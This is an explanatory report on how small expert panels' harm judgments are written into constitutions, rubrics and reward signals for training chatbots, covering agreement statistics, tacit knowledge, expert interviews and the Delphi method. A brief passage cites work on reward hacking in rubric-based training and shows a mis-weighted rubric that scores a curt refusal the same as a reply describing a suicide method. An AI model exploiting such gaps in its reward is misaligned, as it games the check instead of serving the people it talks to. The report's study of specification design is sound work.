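# Turning a Small Expert Community's Harm Judgments into Written Rules for Training AI

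## How a community's judgments become rules that train a model

Companies that build chatbots write down how they want the chatbots to behave, then train the underlying language models to match. Constitutions, model specs, policies, rubrics and labelling guidelines are all specifications, meaning texts intended to define how a model should behave or how someone should judge its outputs. A constitution consists of general principles, while a labelling guideline tells people or models how to label individual cases.

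Some of the material in these documents comes from small groups of experts, such as crisis counsellors, psychiatrists or the moderators of a long-running forum. They can usually tell a harmful reply from an acceptable one, but much of this judgment is tacit, meaning that they exercise it reliably but cannot fully explain it. No company can have a counsellor monitor every conversation, so somebody has to put the judgment in writing. Researchers have tried anonymous surveys in rounds (the Delphi method), structured discussion, constitutions that members vote on, detailed guidelines and collections of decided cases. These methods produce different kinds of agreement, but all of them are used to turn expert judgments into rules for training a model.

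### From a case to a training signal

The chain has five steps:

1. Concrete cases. Somebody collects real or simulated exchanges, each with a user's message and a model's reply.
2. Community verdicts. The members judge each case, for example by calling the reply harmful.
3. Written text. The members, or people working with them, write criteria, principles or definitions that should lead a reader to the same verdicts.
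4. An interpreter. A person or a model applies the text to cases that the members never saw.
5. A training signal. The interpreter's output becomes a label, a ranking or a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of whatever scored well.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a project involving more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated or analysed the model's replies or gave general advice. The company wrote detailed guides, which it called taxonomies, to ideal and undesired behaviour in conversations about psychosis, suicide or emotional reliance on the chatbot, and had outside experts review its definitions. It then trained the model further and measured the result in two ways. An automated evaluation on more than 1,000 hard mental-health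 conversations scored the new model as 92 percent compliant with the taxonomies, against 27 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who judged replies to such conversations found 39 percent fewer undesired replies from the new model than from an older one, GPT-4o. The two figures can't be compared directly because they use different baselines and measure different things. The automated score measures compliance with the written taxonomies, while the clinicians' ratings reflect their own judgment, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

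Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, likens the model to a judge. Lawmakers write rules before they know the cases. The judge applies those rules and earlier decisions, and where several readings fit equally well, chooses one by appeal to justice or policy. A model that applies a specification is in much the same position. The part of the verdict that the specification leaves to the model is called the interpretation gap. A separate loss, the articulation gap, arises earlier, when the community's stated criteria capture less than its verdicts do.

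In an invented example, twelve crisis counsellors each mark the same 300 chatbot replies to people in distress as harmful or acceptable, which produces 3,600 judgments. A drafting team may study 200 of the replies and their verdicts while it writes the rules, but it can't see the other 100, called held-out cases, until the rules are finished. The team could fit the 200 verdicts it has read just by listing each one as an exception, so only the held-out replies can show whether an outsider using the rules would reach the counsellors' verdicts on new replies.

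### What a small expert community is

A small expert community is a group of a few to a few dozen people who share a practice and know it well enough to correct one another's mistakes. Twelve is an ordinary size. *Development of post-disaster psychosocial evaluation and intervention for children*, a South Korean study that assembled such a panel, cites a traditional recommendation of 10 to 15 experts and a later one of 20 to 50. It also notes that the Delphi method does not require a representative sample.

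That last point distinguishes this process from a public consultation. A pollster draws people at random so that their opinions estimate everyone's, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. The twelve counsellors are not a sample of a larger population. Their judgment that a reply is harmful is credible because they have seen what such replies do to callers, and a poll of 1,000 random adults would not correct it. The objection that twelve people are too few to be representative therefore does not apply. By the same reasoning, the counsellors have authority only over what they are competent to judge, which includes what endangers a caller but not how much privacy users in general should give up for safety.

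Who sits on the panel still matters a great deal. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, a comparison of ordinary surveys with Delphi studies, notes that organisers rarely choose panellists at random and usually rely on nomination or professional networks. Panellists with the same training and background can then produce an artificial consensus. This does more damage than it would in a survey, which mostly describes opinion, because a panel's output becomes a recommendation. If twelve counsellors who all trained at one hotline agree that something is harmful, they might be recognising a real harm or repeating a habit of that hotline, and an outsider could not tell which from their verdicts alone.

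### How the text enters training

The oldest method uses human labellers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to give replies that the reward model scores highly. The specification is the instruction sheet the labellers work from. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports a problem that arose at OpenAI when instructions left too much open. Some annotators who ranked replies to self-harm requests favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. Fixing such a mistake often means collecting the labels again.

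Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the labellers of harm with a model. Their method, developed at Anthropic, has two stages:

- Critique and revision. A model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from the constitution, and rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the researchers train a model on the final versions.
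- AI feedback. The newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the better one according to a principle. Those choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

The constitution had only about ten principles, which the researchers chose in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way. They write that the second stage distils "LM interpretations of a set of principles" into the preference model, so the chatbot learns from another model's interpretation of the principles.

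Even the format of a principle involves some interpretation. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain that a general rule is usually rewritten first as a statement for people ("The assistant should...") and then as an instruction for a model ("Choose the response that..."). They had a language model convert 185 rules this way, and 88.5 percent needed no changes. One failure was "Choose the response that seems like a friend", because the rule was meant to describe the assistant, not the response. They also found that positively worded principles matched human preferences better, but models trained on a constitution were better at following negatively worded ones.

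Rubrics break a specification into smaller questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, says rubrics are appealing because they extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, with positive weights for things a reply should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. A model answers yes or no on each criterion. The reward is the weight of the wanted things present plus the weight of the unwanted things absent, divided by the total weight, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

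Suppose the counsellors' rubric for a suicidal message gives 3 points for acknowledging the person's distress, 2 for asking whether they are safe now, and minus 5 for describing a method. Adding 5 to the total and dividing by 10 puts every score between 0 and 1. A reply that only acknowledges the distress scores 0.8. A curt refusal that does none of the three scores 0.5, and so does a reply that acknowledges the distress, asks about safety and describes a method. No counsellor would call those last two replies equally bad. The criteria are sensible but the weights are wrong, and the weights are as much a part of the specification as the wording.

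Mu and colleagues take a similar approach with rule-based rewards, splitting OpenAI's policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judgmental language. A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates is added to an ordinary reward score for helpfulness. The method scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. On replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, average accuracy was 44 percent for the smallest grader and 94 percent for the largest. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and produced a policy, and they treat its design as out of scope.

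A community's judgments can also enter training through a safety classifier, which sorts messages or replies into safe and unsafe. Developers use classifiers to screen a live product or, as Mu and colleagues did, to find prompts for training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts two designs. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and has no access to the policy behind the labels. The newer kind takes the written policy as an input along with each message, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the policy-based one. Examples can apparently convey information that the written policy leaves out or that the model fails to extract from it.

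Rules for sorting cases need far more detail than a constitution. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses a document of over 300 lines for harassment alone.

Current practice combines several of these routes. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, replacing a list of standalone principles with explanations of the reasons behind them. Claude uses the document to generate training material: texts about the constitution, conversations where it might apply, replies that fit it, and rankings of replies. Later work on the company's alignment blog supports the change. Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that the best results came from teaching the model to explain why some actions are better and giving it richer descriptions of its character.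 Anthropic says it wrote the constitution primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes firm rules, defaults that users can override, rubrics and worked examples for grey areas, and tests of, among other things, whether models interpret the document as intended.

In the pipeline in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), four models each interpret the constitution in their own way. Claude Opus 4.6 writes synthetic documents about the constitution, and the researchers train their model on them. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes questions to which the rules apply, and gpt-oss-20b answers them with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers keep the answers that are consistent with the constitution and train on them with the constitution removed from the prompt. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges new answers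 against the constitution, and its judgments supply the reward.

### Measuring agreement

Whether the judges are counsellors or models, someone has to measure how far they agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It can flatter them badly when one verdict is rare. Suppose two of the twelve counsellors rate the same 100 replies:

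| | B: harmful | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: acceptable | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies, which sounds excellent. But two people who each called 10 replies harmful at random would agree on about 82 of them: one where both say harmful (0.1 × 0.1) and 81 where both say acceptable (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement minus the chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

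κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through this table and others with 90 percent agreement. Kappa is 0.74 when both raters put the same 20 cases in the rarer category, and slightly below zero when they have no cases in common there. They regard this sensitivity as a defect and recommend the B-statistic instead, which is 0.88 for the table above. For judgments of harm, the low kappa is arguably more useful, because the counsellors agree easily on the replies that are plainly fine, but of the 15 replies that at least one of them called harmful, both called only 5 harmful. Shankar and Bangdiwala also mention an older suggestion, which is to report agreement separately for each verdict. Here that gives 0.50 for "harmful" and 0.94 for "acceptable".

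This form of kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings, so it suits twelve counsellors who do not all finish every case. It also works for both ordered scales and categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, with 200 individual verdicts (20 harmful, 180 acceptable) and 10 disagreements, the formula gives 1 − (199 × 10)/(20 × 180), or 0.45.

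The usual statistic for numerical ratings, such as scores from 1 to 7, is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For chatbot replies, this is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between replies. The rest comes from the raters and from noise. Values below 0.5 indicate poor reliability, and many researchers regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent. One version of the ICC is lower when a rater scores everything a point higher than a colleague, and another is unaffected, so readers need to know which version was used to interpret a published figure.

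Agreement among experts can be very low. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies on mental health, and the pooled intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.269, meaning that only about 27 percent of the variance reflected differences between the replies. Averaging the ratings makes them more reliable. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the factor with the lowest agreement, the ICC rose from 0.087 for one rater to 0.223 for the mean of three. By the same calculation, the mean of twelve raters with a single-rater ICC of 0.269 would reach about 0.82. But a stable average can still hide a disagreement on principle between two groups of raters, and the disagreement among these psychiatrists was systematic.

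Published agreement figures are easy to confuse because some are corrected for chance and others are not. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation for mental-health chatbots, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among practising clinicians who rated simulated conversations with a shared rubric. If OpenAI's clinicians had each called half of the replies undesirable, 77 percent agreement would be a chance-corrected score (kappa) of only 0.54.

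The same statistics can measure both consistency, which is how often different interpreters of a written text reach the same verdict, and fidelity, which is how often their verdicts match the community's own. Model judges using the VERA-MH rubric had agreement scores of 0.78 with one another and at least 0.77 with the clinicians. But interpreters can also agree with one another much more often than with the community. For example, two outsiders who apply the counsellors' finished rules to the 100 held-out replies might agree with each other on 95 of them and with the counsellors on 70.

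## Why experts cannot fully state how they judge harm

If outsiders applying the counsellors' finished rules match the counsellors on only 70 of the 100 held-out replies, one likely cause is that the counsellors never wrote down everything they used to judge harm. Michael Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that people can pick out a face they know among a million, but usually cannot say how. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the remark could mean either that people cannot put all of this knowledge into words at once, or that some of it can never be put into words. A drafting team needs to know which is true, because more work would improve the rules only in the first case.

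Suppose a woman who was desperate last week tells the chatbot that she has found a new home for her dog and finally feels calm. The chatbot replies that it is glad she is at peace. All twelve counsellors mark this reply, one of the 300, as harmful. When the drafting team asks why, most say that the chatbot should have asked whether she was safe. But they accepted dozens of other replies that did not ask this, so this reason cannot fully explain their judgment.

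### Kinds of tacit knowledge

In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No scientist managed it from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned something essential through personal contact. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds of knowledge that stay unwritten for different reasons:

- Relational tacit knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or it does not occur to them that a listener lacks something. The counsellors may all know that giving away a pet can mean someone has decided to die, and never mention it because no colleague needs telling.
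- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing a bicycle, which no cyclist can use while riding, though a robot with faster reactions might. A counsellor who senses at once that a message is too calm may be in a similar position, because the recognition comes faster than any account of it.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group's way of life. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal. How blunt a counsellor can be before bluntness becomes cruelty is a standard of this sort.

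Collins believes people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He adds that the three usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. A drafting team therefore can't tell which kind it is dealing with just by asking the counsellors.

Thornton objects that Collins analyses tasks instead of what people know. A cyclist's knowledge is still tacit even if a robot can ride a bicycle by following a formula. That seems right as philosophy, but the question about tasks is the useful one for a specification, because the drafting team needs a text that leads to the counsellors' verdicts, even if it describes none of their thinking.

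### When experts give the wrong reasons

An expert's confident but mistaken reason is worse than "I can't explain it", because the drafting team gets no warning and writes the mistake into the rules. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that such mistakes are common. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned the pair's position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

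Another experiment they describe is closer to the counsellors' work. Women read a file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as academically excellent, as having spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her and then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Their estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for her intelligence, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be towards clients, and −0.31 for how much they liked her. People who had never seen the file, and knew the five facts only in summary, were about as accurate on each rating. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgments with theories shared by their culture, and are right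 when the theory happens to be right.

Professional training changes this somewhat. Nisbett and Wilson cite a review of studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how heavily they relied on various indicators, and researchers estimated the real weights from their decisions. The stated and estimated weights differed seriously, but almost always corresponded to some degree. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that these professionals were remembering the rules they had learned in training. Likewise, when counsellors say "It should have asked about safety", which sounds like a line from a manual, they could be repeating their hotline's manual in good faith while basing their verdicts on something else.

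*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this pessimistic picture, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the earlier research selectively and that their participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to expect. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices were less accurate about the weights than that person, which suggests some genuine introspection.

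These people were choosing by their own taste, though, and the researchers had already named the nine attributes. The counsellors have no such list. Somebody has to notice that calm after giving away a dog is a relevant feature before anyone can say how much it counts. The findings of Morris and colleagues are a reason to trust experts about how much the features already named count, but not to assume that experts have named them all.

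### Why a rule does not settle its own application

Even if the counsellors find the missing feature and write, "It is harmful to welcome sudden calm in a desperate person who has just given away something precious," a reader still has to work out how to apply that sentence. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem with number series. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way, almost everyone writes 10, but "in the same way" allows other continuations. Even "add 2" does not rule them all out. Collins points out that someone could add a 2 to the end of the 8 and write 82, then 822. Readers would also have to interpret any further rule about how to read "add".

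Collins concludes that something beyond the words must guide people, and he calls it tacit knowledge. Thornton thinks this misreads Wittgenstein, who denied that a teacher holds back the essential part: "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." Regular drivers don't doubt what a stop sign means, because they share the custom of using it. On either reading, a sentence can be clear to people trained in a practice but not to others. A colleague at the hotline will probably understand "something precious" as the counsellors meant it, but the drafting team has to test whether a language model does.

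The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a related difficulty, which he called open texture, in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart said lawmakers leave such cases open because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in situations they never imagined. The second reason limits what experts can state, and it has nothing to do with tacit knowledge. If the woman gave up her dog because her new flat does not allow pets, the counsellors may be unable to state a judgment about a chatbot that shares her relief because they haven't made one yet.

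### The argument that tacit judgment cannot be written down

Some writers hold that nobody could put an expert's judgment fully into words, however long they tried. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the obstacle is structural and not just a matter of there being too much to write. The paper is mainly about language models, but it makes the same claim about human skill. Applied to the counsellors, the argument has four steps:

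1. Experts judge by more than they can state.
2. The features they use are continuously coupled, meaning that the right weight for each depends on all the others.
3. Written rules are discrete. They sort cases by conditions of the form "if X, then Y".
4. Discrete rules cannot capture continuously coupled relations, so no text of any length can contain the judgment.

Cheng illustrates the coupling with Cook Ding, a butcher in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*. Ding's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used before, which depended on his previous wrist angle. Cheng also cites the expert systems of the 1980s as historical evidence. Their builders interviewed specialists and encoded the answers as if-then rules. This method worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI.

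The first premise fits the reply about the dog at first, because the counsellors' stated reason did not distinguish it from replies they accepted. But if an interviewer shows a counsellor this reply next to an acceptable one to a woman who felt calm after a good week of treatment, the counsellor may well see the difference and name it, and the premise would then no longer fit.

The second premise is also plausible, because calm is reassuring in one of these women and alarming in the other. A drafting team can describe a dependence between two features in one sentence, but twenty yes-or-no features that all affect one another have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and no one could give a verdict on each. If most of those combinations never occur or make no difference, a much shorter text will do. Nobody knows how many matter to a crisis counsellor, but this is the problem of quantity that Cheng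 wanted to set aside.

The third premise fits expert systems better than it fits most specifications. A computer running an expert system needed exact conditions, whereas the reader of a constitution or guideline already understands ordinary language. The counsellors could therefore write "do not congratulate someone whose calm looks like a decision to die" and rely on the reader to recognise that kind of calm. This widens the interpretation gap, because the reader may misidentify it.

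As for the fourth, the counsellors give only two verdicts, so the text can classify the reply about the dog as harmful without reproducing every detail of their thinking. Cheng compares describing a continuous process in words to copying an oil painting in mosaic, and grants that smaller tiles bring the copy closer. A close copy may be enough for a safety rule. A language model running on a digital computer is also a finite set of numbers and instructions, though far too long for a person to read, so discreteness alone can't be the obstacle. The failure of expert systems is evidence that writing such rules is very hard, but doesn't prove it impossible.

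### Drawing knowledge out of one expert

That the counsellors have not stated something does not mean that they can't. Surgeons and psychologists have tested this directly, using a family of interview methods known as cognitive task analysis. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* defines it as the systematic study of a workplace to describe the mental, perceptual and physical processes behind the work. Interviewers have several ways of going about it:

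- Think-aloud protocols. The expert says what comes to mind while doing the task. A counsellor would talk through a reply while deciding whether to mark it as harmful.
- Cued recall. The interviewer goes back over a task with probing questions, such as whether the verdict would change if the woman had kept her dog.
- Critical incidents. The expert reconstructs a difficult case from memory, including what they noticed and which options they rejected.

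Interviews about critical incidents may miss ordinary work. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* asked anaesthesia experts to reflect on complex everyday situations, using scenarios based on earlier observation. Counsellors probably need to be asked about both critical incidents and everyday situations, since a reply can do harm without looking dramatic. The interviewer should also ask for reasons soon after the verdict. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passed, because people forget what was in front of them and fill the gaps from general theories.

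Experts can leave out much of a procedure when they explain it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared three experts' lessons on cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, with a reference list of 46 steps drawn up with the help of three more surgeons. On average, the teachers omitted 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. In later interviews, each expert described about 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 with prompting, which still left 15 unsaid.

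The list came from what surgeons could say, so a step that none of them could put into words would not be on it. The study therefore measured what one expert omits and others can supply. Much of that is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, or skill that has become automatic but that experts can recall when questioned. This is a good reason to interview more than one person. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* also supports this. It studied the insertion of a catheter into a large vein in the neck and produced a checklist with at least six more steps than the published literature. A survey of 13 people then added no steps but supplied most of the 39 decision points.

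Written accounts drawn from experts in this way can also improve other people's performance. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the same neck operation. They asked about equipment, actions, decisions and the conditions for choosing each alternative. Each surgeon corrected a written version of their own interview, and all six reviewed the merged document. Twelve trainees who learned from the resulting material scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, against 15.14 for 14 trainees who had the usual course. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new material, because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews and one of the interviewed surgeons taught the group that used it. It still shows that experts can put into words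 much that their ordinary teaching leaves out.

### Guidance from interviews and guidance from examples

Interviewing experts is slow, and it still depends on what they can say. The alternative is to give a language model a record of what they did and have it write the guidance. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in maths tutoring.

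The interview-based guidance came from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. Over several months they worked with four experienced maths teachers, two of whom helped to build a framework that the other two checked. The teachers rewrote novice tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes, and in weekly meetings explained what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The framework has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options. The strategies include giving a hint, simplifying the question and encouraging the student, but the framework does not specify when to use each one.

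The choices affected how human raters scored GPT-4's replies, which averaged 0.83 with a teacher's choices from the menus, 0.26 with random choices and 0.51 without the framework. When GPT-4 made the choices itself, its replies averaged 0.84, so the menus were useful even without a teacher. The teachers' own replies averaged 1.02.

Cho and colleagues gave a later model, GPT-4o, 320 of the tutoring conversations, each containing a pupil's mistake, a novice's reply and an expert teacher's reply. They asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking as a list of steps. In a second version they limited the list to three steps, like the teachers' framework, and in a third they gave the model no conversations, so it relied on its training. They then tested every set of guidance twice. First, GPT-4o used it to answer 122 mistakes from conversations it had not been given. Then people recruited online,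 who had no experience of maths tutoring, read the guidance and each answered five mistakes. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Interviews with teachers | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
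| GPT-4o, 320 conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o, 320 conversations, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The unrestricted guidance from conversations beat the interview guidance by about 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and 0.52 when novices did. Both differences were statistically significant. Most of the advantage was in how caring the replies sounded. The replies were not significantly more useful to the pupil in either test.

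Cho and colleagues traced this to particular steps. GPT-4o inferred eight steps from the conversations, including acknowledging the student's effort at the start and offering encouragement at the end. The teachers' framework included encouraging and motivating the student only as two options in long lists. Wang and colleagues had asked the teachers to make the novices' replies "more useful and caring", so everyone in those meetings already took caring for granted. This looks like relational tacit knowledge, which the teachers might have put into words if asked one more question.

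Several results weaken the claim in the title. General tips on correcting students, taken from two university teaching sites, scored about as well overall as the guidance from conversations, though they produced less useful replies. When the researchers repeated the first test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guidance from conversations again beat guidance from interviews, but not by significantly more than guidance the models wrote without seeing any conversations did. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older, weaker model, the interview guidance beat the guidance from conversations.

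The scoring is also a problem. Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies, and their average ratings had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.71 overall but only 0.54 on usefulness. GPT-4o also scored its own replies, written with the conversation-based guidance, 0.68 points above the expert teachers' replies, which makes its scores an odd way to test whether the guidance captured what the teachers know. Cho and colleagues measured whether guidance led to replies that GPT-4o rated highly, not whether it led to the choices the teachers would have made.

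Harm judgments would be harder to infer this way, because the counsellors' 3,600 judgments only label replies as harmful or acceptable, while the tutoring data included an expert's own reply to every mistake. A caring tone is also a poor guide to harm, since the chatbot sounded caring when it said it was glad the woman felt at peace.

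## Convergence by anonymous rounds: the Delphi method

Whether the drafting team works from interviews or records, the twelve counsellors have not yet agreed on the rules it proposes. The Delphi method lets experts reach agreement without meeting. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, sometimes over several rounds. The method produces agreement by convergence, meaning that the answers move closer together from one round to the next.

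The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe its aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts an early exercise in which seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end.

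### The steps and what they guard against

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, names three defining features: anonymity, controlled feedback and a group answer that is a statistic, such as the median. In practice a study has about seven steps:

1. Choosing the panel. Organisers pick people for what they know. Recruiting from several hotlines makes it less likely that one hotline's habits pass for expertise, although mixed panels tend to agree on fewer items.
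2. An open first round. Panellists write in their own words what makes a reply harmful, so the organisers' own ideas don't limit the list. Some studies skip this step and start from prepared statements. That would be risky here, because the organisers might never think of calm after giving away a dog.
3. Anonymous rating. The organisers turn the answers into statements, and each panellist rates them alone. This limits the influence of whoever talks most in a meeting. Dalkey saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge".
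4. Controlled feedback. Panellists receive a summary of the ratings. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* adds that they often see their own earlier rating too, and sometimes other people's comments. Dalkey wanted this step to filter out noise, by which he meant talk that serves personal or group interests instead of the problem.
5. Re-rating. Panellists keep or change their ratings. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. A lone dissenter with a good reason therefore gets a chance to give it.
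6. Stopping. Organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds, when most items have reached consensus or when the ratings stop changing. Only the last of these shows that the result is stable.
7. Applying a threshold. The organisers count an item as agreed if enough panellists support it. Fixing the threshold in advance keeps them from choosing one that gives the result they want.

The group answer is a statistic, so the panel can reach it without anyone having to give in. Dalkey expected that opinions might still differ widely at the end.

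The method suits a small panel whose members live far apart. Counsellors who work night shifts in different cities can each fill in a questionnaire when they are free. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what clinical trials should measure, lists this geographic reach as an advantage, but adds that the best way to run such a study is still uncertain. To test the effect of group size, Dalkey drew groups of various sizes from students' answers to factual questions. He found that larger groups had more accurate medians and agreed better with other groups of the same size. Accuracy was still improving at 29 members, the largest size he tried, so a panel of twelve is better than a panel of five but not as good as a larger one.

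### What it takes to pass

Delphi studies have no standard threshold for consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies and found that 81 percent defined consensus as a percentage of panellists in agreement. The required percentage ranged from 40 to 100, with a median of 75.

Suppose the drafting team proposes this rule: "When someone who was recently desperate suddenly becomes calm, it is harmful to welcome the change without asking whether they are safe." The counsellors rate it from 1 (reject) to 9 (accept), and a score of 7 or more counts as support.

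| | Ratings, lowest to highest | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Round two | 2, 4, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 9 of 12 (75%) |

After seeing the first round's results, two counsellors raise their scores to 7, and the rule passes a 75 percent threshold. The median is 7 in both rounds, so a team that defined consensus as a median of at least 7 would have accepted the rule after the first.

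On a panel this small, changing the percentage may not change how many supporters a rule needs. Thresholds of 70 and 75 percent both require nine out of twelve, while 80 percent requires ten. Some studies also limit opposition. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home* requires at least 70 percent of experts to score an item 7 or more and at most 15 percent to score it 3 or less. The counsellors' rule would pass because only one of them scored it that low, but a second low score would have blocked it.

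Dropouts can create a consensus without anyone changing their mind. If three of the five counsellors who scored the rule below 7 had left after round one, the seven supporters would have made up 78 percent of the remaining nine. The panel in *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* had 16 people in the first round, 11 in the second and 12 in the third, so the number of supporters needed to reach 70 percent fell from 12 to 8 and then rose to 9. A drafting team should therefore report the number of supporters and dropouts along with the percentage.

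### Agreement for different reasons

The nine supporters may have different reasons for their scores. Five might accept the rule because unexplained calm can be a sign that someone has decided to die, and the other four because anyone who was desperate a week ago needs a safety check, whatever their mood today.

A new case divides them. A man who wrote in despair while waiting for a biopsy result now says that the result was clear and he feels calm. The chatbot says it is glad and doesn't ask about his safety. The five find this acceptable, since the calm has an obvious cause, while the four call it harmful. An outsider following the rule's wording would also call it harmful, contradicting most of the people who voted for the rule. Because the panel rated only the wording, the rating could not show that members would apply it differently.

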